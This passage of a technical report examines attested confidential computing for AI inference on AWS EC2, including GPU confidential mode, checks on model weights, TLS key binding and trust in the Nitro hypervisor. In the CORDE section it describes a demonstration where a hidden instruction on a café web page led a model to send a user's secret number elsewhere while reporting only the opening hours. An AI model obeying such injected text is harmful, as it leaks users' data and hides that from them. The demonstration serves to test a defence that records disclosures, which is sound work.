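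Amazon's claim about logins can be true even if its staff read some stored prompts. The hospital has to ask where each copy of a note goes, because evidence from a machine covers only what happens on that machine.

### What it costs to run such a machine

Engineers usually investigate a fault by logging in, reading files and watching the program run. Without a shell, they can see only what the image was designed to report. They can build a second image that allows logins and try to reproduce the fault there. Its PCR4 value differs, so the hospital won't send it any notes, and the engineers have to test with invented ones. Faults that depend on an unusual note, or appear only after weeks of operation, may be hard to reproduce.

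Emergency repairs are slower for the same reason. Sidero Labs' *To SSH is human, but that doesn't mean we should* describes an engineer who wrote the rules against logging in to make fixes by hand, but does it anyway when a manager wants an immediate fix. Sidero Labs sells a system without SSH, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Still, its example shows why a rule is likely to fail when the pressure is greatest. On a machine without logins, the engineer can't take this shortcut, and the service may stay down longer.

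Even a one-line fix means repeating AWS's whole build and registration procedure, updating any key policy that specifies an exact image, and replacing every running instance. Each new instance also has to fetch and decrypt the model. In Amazon's demonstration, this took long enough for a 4 GB model that the engineers prepared it in advance, and many models are far larger.

Every rebuild also makes work for the hospital or its reviewers, who have to examine the changes before accepting the new value. The developer can reduce this work by grouping minor patches into scheduled releases, but urgent security fixes can't wait, so it helps to prepare a fast review process beforehand. It also helps to keep the previous approved image ready in case the new one fails, unless the previous one has a dangerous flaw.

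Removing SSH can also conflict with security rules written for ordinary machines. The US defence department's security checklist for Amazon Linux 2023, as published by STIG Viewer (2026), requires assessors to verify that the SSH server package is installed. An organisation bound by the checklist would need to justify an exception, even though removing SSH makes the machine safer.

The least visible drawback is that engineers may be tempted to log more. After an outage that nobody could explain, they may ask for the full text of failed requests, or for memory dumps. Both would send patient notes to a log server where staff can still log in. The new image would have a new PCR4 value, but a reviewer looking only for login services could easily approve it.

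The developer can instead add more counters, timings and error codes, which help locate a fault without revealing what a patient's note contains. If engineers sometimes need the full text, the program can encrypt it to a key the hospital holds, and the hospital can decide which records to release. Reviewers should examine any change to logging as carefully as they would a new login service.

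## How far does the proof reach into GPUs, model weights and user connections?

A machine that nobody can log in to still relies on things outside its measured image. A patient note reaches it over an encrypted connection, and its processor sends the note to a GPU, which combines it with weights that usually come from separate storage. PCR4 can stay the same even if the GPU runs altered firmware, the developer substitutes a cheaper model, or the connection ends at a different machine.

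### What PCR4 covers on a GPU instance

EC2 instance attestation also works on instances with GPUs or Amazon's own AI chips, such as Trainium. The operating system controls these accelerators through a driver, which is part of an attestable AMI, so an engineer who installs a driver that copies notes on their way to the GPU changes PCR4. AWS lists drivers, other software and the boot process among the things attestation can prove.

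The GPU also has a small processor that runs its own firmware, and it has settings such as whether debugging is on. PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12 don't record any of this. Because the hospital has no measurement of the GPU, it has to rely on AWS's statement that its operators have no way to access data that customers send to an accelerator. AWS mentioned AI chips and GPUs when it launched instance attestation, but didn't describe any evidence signed by the accelerators themselves.

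### Protection inside the accelerator or around it

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator into a protected system. In the first, the accelerator itself isolates its memory, decrypts incoming data, encrypts its results, turns off debugging and signs evidence of its state. The second bridges an accelerator without these features to a TEE on the main processor.

If the accelerator has its own protection, the main processor may not need a TEE. When only the accelerator can obtain the key to the notes, the processor passes along data it can't read. But a program on the processor that has to handle readable notes needs its own TEE, where it decrypts the notes and re-encrypts them for the accelerator.

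A designer can build a bridge by having the hardware or hypervisor let only the TEE access the accelerator, or by treating the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. An EC2 GPU instance with an attestable AMI is closest to the second design. This needs no special GPU, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bridge is "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. The accelerator must also isolate its memory and keep debugging off, and on EC2 the hospital has no signed evidence that it does.

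### How NVIDIA's confidential mode works

NVIDIA builds the protection into the GPU. Its confidential mode also needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor side, made with a technology such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out. Software in that virtual machine checks the GPU before giving it any data. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the check for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200:

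1. The software sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and its measurements, signed with an attestation key that it created when it started. A permanent identity key inside the GPU signs the attestation key.
3. The software follows the certificates for these keys back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
4. It reads the versions of the driver and the GPU's firmware from the report, and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions.
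5. It accepts the GPU only if every measurement matches.

Unlike AWS's procedure for NitroTPM documents, NVIDIA's procedure for GPU attestation checks for revoked certificates, so NVIDIA can withdraw a compromised key before its certificate expires. But NVIDIA supplies both the certificates and the reference values. A match shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released. Outsiders can't trace that firmware to its source code, which NVIDIA keeps closed.

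The processor and GPU set up a shared encryption key. In normal operation the GPU reads directly from the machine's memory, but in confidential mode it can't access the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there, decrypts it and checks that it hasn't been altered. Results come back the same way, and the driver also encrypts its commands to the GPU. Someone who controls the host can read the bounce buffer but sees only encrypted data.

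Sources differ on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say that data stays encrypted there, but their detailed list of what confidential computing mode encrypts includes only traffic between chips. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, say that the GPU's memory and computing cores work on unencrypted data, which fits that list better. If Verma and Drean are right, the GPU protects data in its memory by blocking the host's access, without encryption as a second barrier.

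Confidential mode also restricts tools that could leak data. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler could not trace work on the GPU and that precise timers were unavailable, both by design. They had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to get some of their timings. A genuine GPU can run in confidential mode with debugging on, so a program that checks the GPU has to confirm that it is in production mode.

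The mode keeps out the host but not an administrator inside the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a root shell in a confidential virtual machine. Their system releases keys only to a measured application and turns off memory dumps. A hospital that accepts evidence from the GPU still has to check the image for ways to log in.

### Eight GPUs, and the uncertain position on EC2

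Large models often need several GPUs, and GPU confidential computing now supports this within a single server. In June 2026, Verma and Drean, who work for the confidential inference company Tinfoil, published tests on eight H200s, and on eight of the newer B300s, inside Intel TDX virtual machines. Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s the same month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, predates these results and states, citing an earlier work, that multiple GPUs aren't yet supported.

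GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. According to Verma and Drean, Hopper GPUs in confidential mode leave NVLink traffic unencrypted and instead isolate the GPUs as a group. Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300, encrypt this traffic. A hospital that wants encryption on every link between chips therefore needs Blackwell or later.

The survey's concern still partly applies to work spread over many servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't test traffic between servers and consider it harder to handle in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Rubin GPUs, and says the Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends it to a whole rack. A training run on thousands of GPUs would still need far more than one rack.

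Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced on 1 December that EC2's P7 instances, which use Rubin GPUs and include NVL72 systems, were generally available. But customers can use NVIDIA's confidential mode only if the cloud provider offers it with a confidential virtual machine. AWS's overview of its confidential computing features doesn't mention this mode. Neither does Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, who quotes AWS's chief executive crediting Nitro for the security of AWS's GPU instances.

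EC2 may have the mode despite this silence, but a hospital shouldn't assume that it can get a report signed by the GPU there. It should ask AWS for written confirmation and test the check itself. Google Cloud does document confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), and Microsoft's Azure also rents them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists several smaller companies, including Tinfoil, that sell confidential inference as a finished service.

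### Which model did the machine load?

The hospital wants to know that it is using the model it tested, and the developer wants to keep that model's weights secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose image that can load any model, so that the image rarely has to change. But its measurement is the same whichever model it loads, so the hospital's check still passes if the developer quietly switches to a smaller one.

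The developer can prevent this doubt by building the weights into the root file system, where the root hash covers them. But everyone who receives the image for review also receives the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that an image can't contain the model owner's secrets, because others could extract them. This approach therefore suits openly published models. It also makes the image much larger, and the developer has to rebuild and upload all of it for each new model.

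The image can instead contain only a hash (digest) of the weights. At startup, a measured program downloads the weights, hashes them and refuses to load them if the hash doesn't match. For a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each, the program has to read all 64 GB before it can use any of the weights. It also has to load the same bytes it hashed. If it leaves the file on a disk that an administrator controls, the administrator could replace the file after the check.

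A read-only disk with dm-verity avoids that gap, because the kernel checks each block as it reads it. Tinfoil puts openly published weights on such a disk and lists the disk's root hash in a configuration file. A hash of that file is on the kernel command line, which the signed measurements cover. Changing one weight therefore changes the root hash, the configuration file, the command line and the measurements. A developer on EC2 could do the same by putting the root hash of a weights disk inside the UKI, where PCR4 would cover it.

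None of these methods keeps the weights secret. To do that, the developer can encrypt them and have KMS release the key only to an approved image. But encryption doesn't prove to the hospital which model is running, because the developer also has the key and can encrypt a different model with it without changing the image or PCR4.

| Method | Shows the hospital which model loaded | Keeps the weights secret |
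|---|---|---|
| Weights inside the image | Yes | No |
| Digest in measured code | Yes | Only if also encrypted |
| Verified read-only disk | Yes, if measured code fixes the root hash | Only if also encrypted |
| Key released after attestation | No | Yes, from anyone without another way to the key |

A developer can meet both aims by combining a digest with key release. The image contains the digest of the unencrypted weights. After attestation, the measured program obtains the key, decrypts the weights and compares their hash with the digest before loading them. The hospital can't recover the weights from the digest, but it can ask an auditor who tested the model privately whether the digest matches the weights they tested.

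Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that, for the most dangerous models, RAND's recommendations effectively require a TEE to generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, which rules out the cloud provider's key service. They also advise protecting the encrypted weights, because a thief could keep them until someone finds a way to break the encryption or steal the key.

### A service that checks its own GPU and weights

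Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe a working service that joins these pieces. Their system, CORDE, ran Qwen3-32B, an openly published model, on one H100 in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine on Azure. It starts as follows:

1. The virtual machine boots, and its signed evidence covers both its image and its permitted containers, including their hashes, startup commands and attached storage.
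2. A program in this measured configuration checks the GPU's evidence and confirms that the GPU is in production confidential mode.
3. A loader compares the downloaded weights with digests in the container image. It also checks the model's settings and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.
4. vLLM, an open-source model server, loads the model only if both checks succeed.

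The tokenizer and settings need checking because a change to either can alter the answers even if the weights are correct.

A user of CORDE checks the measurement of the software that examines the GPU's report and hashes the weights, instead of doing either directly. Hospitals therefore don't each have to obtain NVIDIA's reference values, but a reviewer has to read the checking code carefully. If that code ignored a failed GPU check, the service would still start and its measurement would still match. Tinfoil delegates the GPU check in the same way, and its machines stop booting if a GPU fails the check.

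A developer on EC2 could implement the same check on model weights without special hardware, because it needs only measured code and a digest of the weights. The GPU check would also require AWS to offer NVIDIA's confidential computing mode.

### Where the encrypted connection ends

TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses, encrypts the hospital's connection to the service. The server proves that it has the private key for a certificate that matches its domain name. But the developer owns the domain name and can put a valid certificate on any machine, including one that copies notes. The hospital could ask for attestation evidence over the same connection, but that machine could get genuine evidence from an approved machine and pass it on. This is the same relay attack that threatens NitroTPM documents, and encrypting each note to a key in the evidence again prevents it. To protect an entire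 TLS connection, the service can instead bind the connection's own key to the evidence:

1. A program on the approved machine generates a TLS key pair at startup and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It requests evidence that includes the public key or its hash. On EC2, the document's user data field can hold this.
3. The hospital checks the evidence, then compares the key inside it with the key that the server uses for the TLS connection.
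4. If the keys differ, the hospital closes the connection without sending a note.

An altered machine can forward genuine evidence from an approved machine, but its own TLS key won't match that evidence. It can't use the approved machine's key either, because TLS requires the server to prove that it has the private key. At most, it can pass the connection through to the approved machine, and then it sees only encrypted data.

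The binding fails if the private key leaves the approved machine. Large services often put a load balancer in front of their servers to decrypt incoming connections and distribute the requests. If the developer gives the load balancer the attested key, the hospital's comparison succeeds but the load balancer can read every note. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the user's data isn't confidential from the service provider when the provider decrypts requests before they reach the TEE. The load balancer has to forward connections without decrypting them, or run on an attested machine itself.

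Tinfoil sends requests through an attested router. The user's software verifies the router before sending it a request, and the router verifies the machine running the chosen model before forwarding the request. The list of published software allowed to serve each model is compiled into the router, so changing the list changes the router's measurement. Tinfoil's ordinary servers can direct the router to model machines but can't make it accept one running unapproved software. The router repeats its checks periodically and whenever a machine's TLS key changes.

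The hospital still has to examine what the router sends elsewhere. Tinfoil's router sends token counts, the model's name, the time and the customer's account key to an ordinary billing server. Tinfoil says this data contains no prompts or answers, and reviewers can check this in the router's published code.

Software can also encrypt each message separately instead of relying on TLS. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype in which the user's software agrees on a temporary key with the TEE and checks that the TEE has a genuine H100 in confidential mode. Only the TEE can then decrypt the prompts. Here too, the key has to be tied to the evidence, or a relay could agree on its own key with the user.

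### When the user has only a browser

A hospital can install software that checks attestation evidence, but a doctor or patient may have only a web browser. Browsers check that a TLS certificate matches the domain name, but they don't check attestation evidence, and code on a web page can't require the connection to use a particular TLS key.

Tinfoil's JavaScript library works around this by checking the evidence from within the page. It takes a second public key from the evidence and uses it to encrypt the body of each request. The browser then sends the request over an ordinary TLS connection. Servers along the way can read the headers, which they need for tasks such as routing and billing, but only the attested machine can decrypt the body.

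The page's code now performs the check, so the user has to trust whoever supplies that code. If the developer's web server supplies the page, the developer could send one doctor a version that skips the check or copies each note before encrypting it. The attested machine would be unchanged, so reviewers who examined it would find nothing wrong.

The hospital can avoid this by hosting the page itself with a version of the library that it has reviewed. It could also run a gateway on its own network that accepts connections from staff browsers, verifies the remote machine and forwards the notes. The gateway can read the notes, but they already belong to the hospital. A patient at home has neither option and must trust either the website to perform the check or someone else to provide software that does.

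### A record of what leaves the machine

A machine can still send the hospital's notes elsewhere after receiving them over a connection that ends at the right place. The hospital might want this, for example when the model looks up a patient's medicines in an external database. The provider may also need some information to investigate misuse or faults, as with the retention of prompts on Bedrock.

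CORDE allows such disclosures but requires the AI service to record them first. Each record contains the exact data, the recipient and the reason. A separate service called the ledger, which runs in its own TEE, stores the records. The AI service can send the data only after the ledger confirms that it has saved the record.

Shiina and colleagues enforce this with a Rust library that labels everything derived from a user's input, including summaries and search queries. The program can send a labelled value out only with a confirmed record. An automated check also looks for code that could leak a value another way, such as by writing it to a file.

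The provider might still try to hide a record. Suppose the ledger has numbered seven disclosures of the hospital's data from 1 to 7 and signed a statement that the latest number is 7. If the provider leaves out the fifth, the hospital sees the gap. The provider could instead run two genuine ledgers, write the fifth record to one and show the hospital the other. Before sending any data, the hospital therefore checks which ledger key the AI service uses, and it later accepts only records signed with that key.

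In a demonstration, a user gave the model a secret reference number, asked it not to share the number, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address, and the model followed it. The model's answer mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the ledger recorded the full request, including the number, which gave the user evidence of the leak.

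Shiina and colleagues also ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which a model uses simulated online services. The average task took 0.44 per cent longer with CORDE, 154.34 seconds compared with 153.66. All 13,402 requests that the outside services received matched a record. The model completed only 96 of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the test is better evidence of how much record-keeping slows an assistant than of how well such an assistant works.

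These results depend on trusting vLLM, which the library doesn't check, so reviewers have to confirm that vLLM can't send data out by itself. The design also assumes that the provider won't disguise what it records, for instance by encrypting a note so that only the provider can read it. The ledger would record that disclosure, but the hospital might not recognise the note in it.

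## How much rests on trusting Amazon?

Every check that the hospital can make on an EC2 instance ends at a signature from the Nitro Hypervisor. Amazon writes the hypervisor, installs it and updates it. The main objection to this form of attestation runs as follows:

1. NitroTPM is part of the Nitro System, so Amazon's own software holds the PCR values.
2. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the attestation document, using a certificate that leads back to Amazon's root.
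3. A verifier can confirm that the signature is genuine, but has no independent way to confirm that the signed values are true.
4. None of the document's fields contains a measurement of the hypervisor.

A hypervisor altered by Amazon or an intruder could start an image that copies patient notes but sign the approved image's PCR4 value. It could also start the approved image, report the registers correctly and read the notes from the instance's memory. Encrypting the notes to the key in the attestation document wouldn't prevent this, because the matching private key is in the same memory.

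Amazon accepts that its customers have to trust someone. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Amazon vice president Wilson (2026) says that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust" and groups the company's safeguards into four layers: hardware, software, contracts and auditing.

### Two registers that never change

PCR0 and PCR1 record the firmware and its settings on a PC, but on EC2 they always hold the same values. Amazon controls the early boot code, and AWS says constant values allow it to update that code safely. If PCR0 changed with each update, a key policy that included it would stop releasing keys, even though the customer had changed nothing.

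However, this early code runs before the UKI, when nothing in the customer's image can check it. A malicious version could start a different kernel after the firmware records the approved hash, and all the registers would look right. The hospital couldn't tell that Amazon had updated the code, let alone what the update did.

Recording the real values in PCR0 would make Amazon's ordinary updates visible. Outsiders could ask what each new value stood for, and notice if one hospital's machine reported a value no other customer had seen. Customers who didn't want their keys to depend on Amazon's updates could leave PCR0 out of their policies. Recording the values still wouldn't answer the main objection, since an altered hypervisor could put a false value in PCR0 too.

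### How the Nitro System keeps Amazon's staff out

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes an EC2 server as two separate domains, usually in one case. The main board has the Intel, AMD or Graviton processors that run customers' instances. The Nitro Cards have their own processors and firmware, and handle the network, the storage and Amazon's management commands. One card, the Nitro Controller, is in charge of the whole server. The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and extends the Controller's authority to it. A server starts in this order:

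1. The Nitro Controller runs code built into its chip, which begins measuring and checking the Controller's firmware.
2. Keys locked in a TPM decrypt the data needed to continue, but only if the firmware hasn't changed. If it has, the server goes out of service.
3. The Security Chip holds the main processors in reset while the Controller checks the main board's firmware.
4. The main processors start, and the Controller loads a signed copy of the Nitro Hypervisor from a read-only drive.

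This is measured boot with sealed keys, but Amazon is the only verifier. The attestation document a customer receives includes none of these measurements.

The hypervisor has no shell, no network software and no general-purpose file system. Amazon's engineers can't log in to it, and an intruder who exploited a bug in it would find few tools there. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor never initiates communication. It waits for commands from the Nitro Controller, which waits for authenticated commands from Amazon's management systems. Those systems also poll the Controller for its logs. An unrequested outgoing message therefore indicates a fault or an intrusion, and raises an alarm.

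Operators maintain the servers through a limited set of administrative APIs. AWS says that every call is authenticated and logged, and that none gives access to customer data. AWS also commits to the limits on operator access contractually, in its Service Terms.

Outsiders can check little of this directly. Anyone can read the Service Terms, and the hospital could sue if Amazon broke them, but it would first have to find out. A researcher can rent an instance and try to break out of it, which tests the barrier between customers but not what Amazon itself can do. The public can read descriptions of the cards, the chip and the hypervisor but can't inspect them, and Amazon keeps the administrative logs. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* also cites continuous audits and certifications. These give the hospital some reason to believe Amazon follows its procedures, but they don't identify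 the software on a particular server.

### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the system's design. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists the seven claims under review:

- No employee of the cloud provider can log in to a host.
- No administrative API can access customer content on a host.
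- No employee can access customer content on instance storage or encrypted network disks.
- No employee can access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation.
- The system always logs access to those APIs.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

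*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of NCC's report, describes several weeks of discussion and analysis, with further work over several months. The consultants interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. They used an AWS system to read internal design documents and made no copies. They concluded that the architecture fully supported all seven claims, and found no gap in the design that would undermine them.

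The report adds some detail to Amazon's own account. An operator's access token expires quickly and works only for the resources it names. Quotas limit how many servers one operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do only about as much damage as a small hardware failure. The design also forbids emergency procedures that bypass the security controls, which are a common weakness in other systems.

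NCC's review did not cover the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their software, or the physical security of the data centres. The consultants did no practical testing and did not review the implementation in detail. They say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them or confirm that the finished system matches its design.

A review of this kind can find a gap in the controls, such as an administrative command that would let an operator copy an instance's memory. It would miss a coding error in a control that looks sound in the documents, or a feature that Amazon left out of them. The review took place more than two years before Amazon launched EC2 instance attestation, and none of the seven claims covers whether the hypervisor signs true PCR values.

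Redford and Kuan's analysis of the seventh claim relies partly on motives. They argue that Amazon's procedures would stop a malicious developer or operator from adding unauthorised functions, and that everyone with the power to approve software has an incentive to prevent it. The argument is reasonable when applied to a rogue employee, but much weaker if Amazon's management decides to change the software, because the change would then be authorised.

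### A proof about the hypervisor's code

Amazon has since produced stronger evidence about part of the hypervisor that NCC didn't examine. In June 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine on all instances that use Graviton5, its newest in-house processor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes it as a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices.

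The original Nitro Hypervisor controlled how virtual machines ran and enforced the separation between them. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the new design splits these jobs. The larger part of the hypervisor still creates virtual machines and allocates resources, but it can no longer access their contents directly. It must send a request to the isolation engine, which checks it before acting. An intruder who took over the larger part would still have to get past the engine to read a patient's note.

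Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and proved theorems about it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. When Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced the work in December 2025, the models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines. By June 2026 they had grown to about 330,000. They establish four kinds of property:

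| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires |
| Memory safety | The code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use |
| No runtime errors | The code never stops because of an unhandled error |
| Confidentiality and integrity | Nobody without authorisation can read or change a virtual machine's private data |

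One specification covers a virtual processor's request to turn itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return a particular error code and leave everything else unchanged. The proof shows that the code does this in every state the specification allows, whereas a test would check only some of those states.

Confidentiality needs a different definition, because it concerns what someone can learn from the system. Write s ≈ t if an observer can't tell state s from state t. Ignoring permitted disclosures, the proof has to show that for every step the system can take:

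if s ≈ t, then step(s) ≈ step(t)

Suppose two machines both have a public value of 0, but one has a private value of 0 and the other a private value of 1. An observer who sees only public values can't tell them apart. If a program then sets the public value to 1 whenever the private value is 1, the public values become 0 and 1. The observer can now work out the private value, so the program fails the test. Under this rule, an observer covered by the proof learns nothing from the engine's actions about whether a hospital note mentions diabetes or asthma.

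The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues say it covers the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of memory-access faults. Saidi describes the coverage as the core life cycle of a virtual machine, from starting it to shutting it down. Management of PCI devices and of the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices, is still to be proved. The PCI part matters for AI because GPUs normally connect to a server as PCI devices.

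The theorems also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. *Isabelle/HOL*, an article by Amazon's verification team on a University of Washington website, notes that the proof relies on a formal description of the Graviton5 processor. If the real processor behaves differently, the machine can leak data even if the theorems are valid. The article also reports that the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of similar size, have observed no bugs in its verified code, although they still test the unverified parts and some of the assumptions.

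None of the four properties covers NitroTPM or whether the attestation document is true. A flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor might therefore produce a false document even if the engine kept every virtual machine's memory private. The hospital could then send its notes to an altered image, believing it was the approved one.

### GPUs, source code and the version on the server

Amazon has tied the engine to Graviton5, and none of the announced Graviton5 instances has a GPU. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) reported in June that two general-purpose types, M9g and M9gd, were available, with compute-optimised and memory-optimised types planned for later in the year. The hospital could run a small model on a Graviton5 processor. If its model needs a GPU, the hospital should assume that the proof doesn't apply to its machine unless AWS confirms that it does.

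InfoQ also says the verified boundary provides a stronger guarantee than any competing cloud instance. That is a fair claim about separation between customers who share a server. It doesn't show how the boundary compares with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, which are designed to protect a virtual machine even from a malicious hypervisor.

At the June launch, Saidi said Amazon planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, but gave no date. Outsiders already have AutoCorrode, the general open-source proof library that Amazon built for the project. PLDI also advertised a 2026 tutorial, *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, with exercises based on examples from the engine, but neither the library nor the tutorial is enough to check the complete result.

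Access to the full proof would be more useful than another design review, because outsiders could repeat the check. Isabelle is free, and Amazon's verification team says an ordinary laptop could check an earlier version of the proof, about a quarter of a million lines long, in half an hour. Reviewers would still have to read the specifications, since code can be proved to meet a specification that describes the wrong behaviour.

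They would also need evidence that Amazon's servers run the code they had reviewed. As with the hospital's own image, this would require a build that outsiders can repeat and a signed measurement from the running machine. EC2 doesn't provide such a measurement of the hypervisor. AWS can also replace the hypervisor while instances are running, with almost no effect on them, so even a correct measurement might not describe the software running a day later.

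### Does Nitro count as confidential computing?

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by processing it in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Consortium Sets the Scene* also notes that the group considers only hardware-based TEEs. AWS defines confidential computing more broadly, as using specialised hardware and its firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing. On its current product page, AWS describes its confidential computing as "always on".

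Critics of Amazon's usage can point out that the hypervisor is software and belongs to Amazon, the party the customer wants protection from. The processor is designed to protect a confidential virtual machine from a malicious hypervisor. On an ordinary Nitro instance, the hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be neither faulty nor malicious for the security claim to hold. Mithril Security, which develops confidential AI tools, notes that some confidential computing products are designed to have a very small trusted computing base, but Nitro Enclaves are not.

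The word "attested" is also a problem for "always on", because an instance that starts from an ordinary image has the Nitro System's protections but can't prove to the hospital what software it is running. Amazon's claim for such an instance depends entirely on the design of the host.

AWS replies that customers mainly want protection from the cloud operator, not from their own staff, and that the Nitro System's dedicated hardware provides it. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, an independent commentary, also counts Nitro Enclaves as a form of confidential computing. Unmitigated Risk argues in a separate timeline that Amazon designed enclaves for the cloud from the start, while other companies adapted desktop technology that researchers then broke repeatedly.

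Memory encryption doesn't resolve the dispute. AWS encrypts the memory of all instances on recent processors, but describes this as an extra defence against physical attacks on the memory. The encryption doesn't by itself stop a hypervisor from reading memory through the processor, which decrypts the data. Only instances with SEV-SNP switched on get their own encryption keys.

The two sides mostly agree on how the Nitro System works but disagree about whether a system can be "confidential" when the cloud provider remains in the trusted computing base. Amazon's definition allows this, and the Consortium's wording is ambiguous about how much of the isolation has to come from hardware. But an ordinary Nitro instance doesn't remove the provider from the trusted computing base. A hospital whose contract asks only for "confidential computing" could get either kind of system, so it should specify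 whom the machine has to keep out.

### If a government orders Amazon to help

Redford and Kuan say that their findings give no assurance about later policy changes, whether voluntary or compelled. A court or government agency might order Amazon to provide a customer's data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 applies to data that a provider possesses or controls, even if the data is abroad.

The Nitro System limits what Amazon can hand over under such an order. If no administrative API can read an instance's memory, Amazon can truthfully answer that it has no existing means of retrieving the notes there. This is a benefit of removing access instead of only forbidding staff to use it. The Nitro System doesn't protect copies that Amazon can read elsewhere, such as on an unencrypted disk or in a stored prompt.

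An order to create a new means of access would be harder to resist by technical means. Amazon could write a hypervisor that copies memory, sign it and install it on a running server. The internal approvals that stop a rogue employee wouldn't help, because the company could instruct everyone involved to approve the change. PCR4 would still match, and a secrecy order could prevent Amazon from telling the hospital. The Service Terms probably wouldn't help either, since a private contract doesn't normally excuse a company from obeying a valid legal order.

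It is less clear whether a court could require this. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided the question. The answer may differ between countries.

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing in general too weak to stop targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. It recommends that customers facing that threat avoid shared infrastructure run by a provider they can't trust, and suggests using confidential computing on dedicated hardware as an additional layer of defence. For the hospital, that would mean giving up much of the convenience of renting a machine.

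## Does evidence signed by the processor remove the need to trust the cloud provider?

With SEV-SNP and TDX, the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and stops the hypervisor from changing that memory. The processor also signs the attestation report, whereas on an ordinary EC2 instance the hypervisor signs it. A hypervisor altered to copy patient notes should therefore get only encrypted data, and it can't forge a report without the processor's key. But the provider still supplies some of the software that the report describes, and it owns the building where the processor is installed.

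### How the processor reports what it started

An AMD server chip contains the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor separate from the main ones. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor hashes the machine's initial memory and the initial state of its virtual processors to produce the launch measurement. A program in the machine can later request a signed report containing this measurement, the versions of AMD's firmware, and 64 bytes supplied by the program. Those bytes can hold a nonce or the hash of a public key, which serve the same purposes as in a NitroTPM document.

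The firmware versions matter because researchers keep finding flaws in AMD's firmware. Before SEV-SNP, one fixed key per chip signed every report. An attacker could install an old, flawed version, steal the key and sign reports that claimed to come from the newest version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD tied the key to the firmware version instead. Each chip has a secret root seed, s₂₅₅, and hashing it repeatedly gives a seed for each earlier version. In simplified form:

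sₙ₋₁ = H(sₙ)

Firmware version 10 can calculate s₉ from s₁₀, but it would have to reverse the hash function to get s₁₁. If someone breaks version 10, the hospital can still accept reports from version 11 onwards, as long as the root seed stays secret.

Intel splits attestation between two pieces of software. The TDX module, which runs in a protected mode of the processor between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machines, produces a report on each machine. An enclave built with SGX, Intel's older technology, then checks the report and signs it. TDX also has four runtime registers, which software in the virtual machine can extend after launch, much as it extends PCRs.

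### SEV-SNP on EC2

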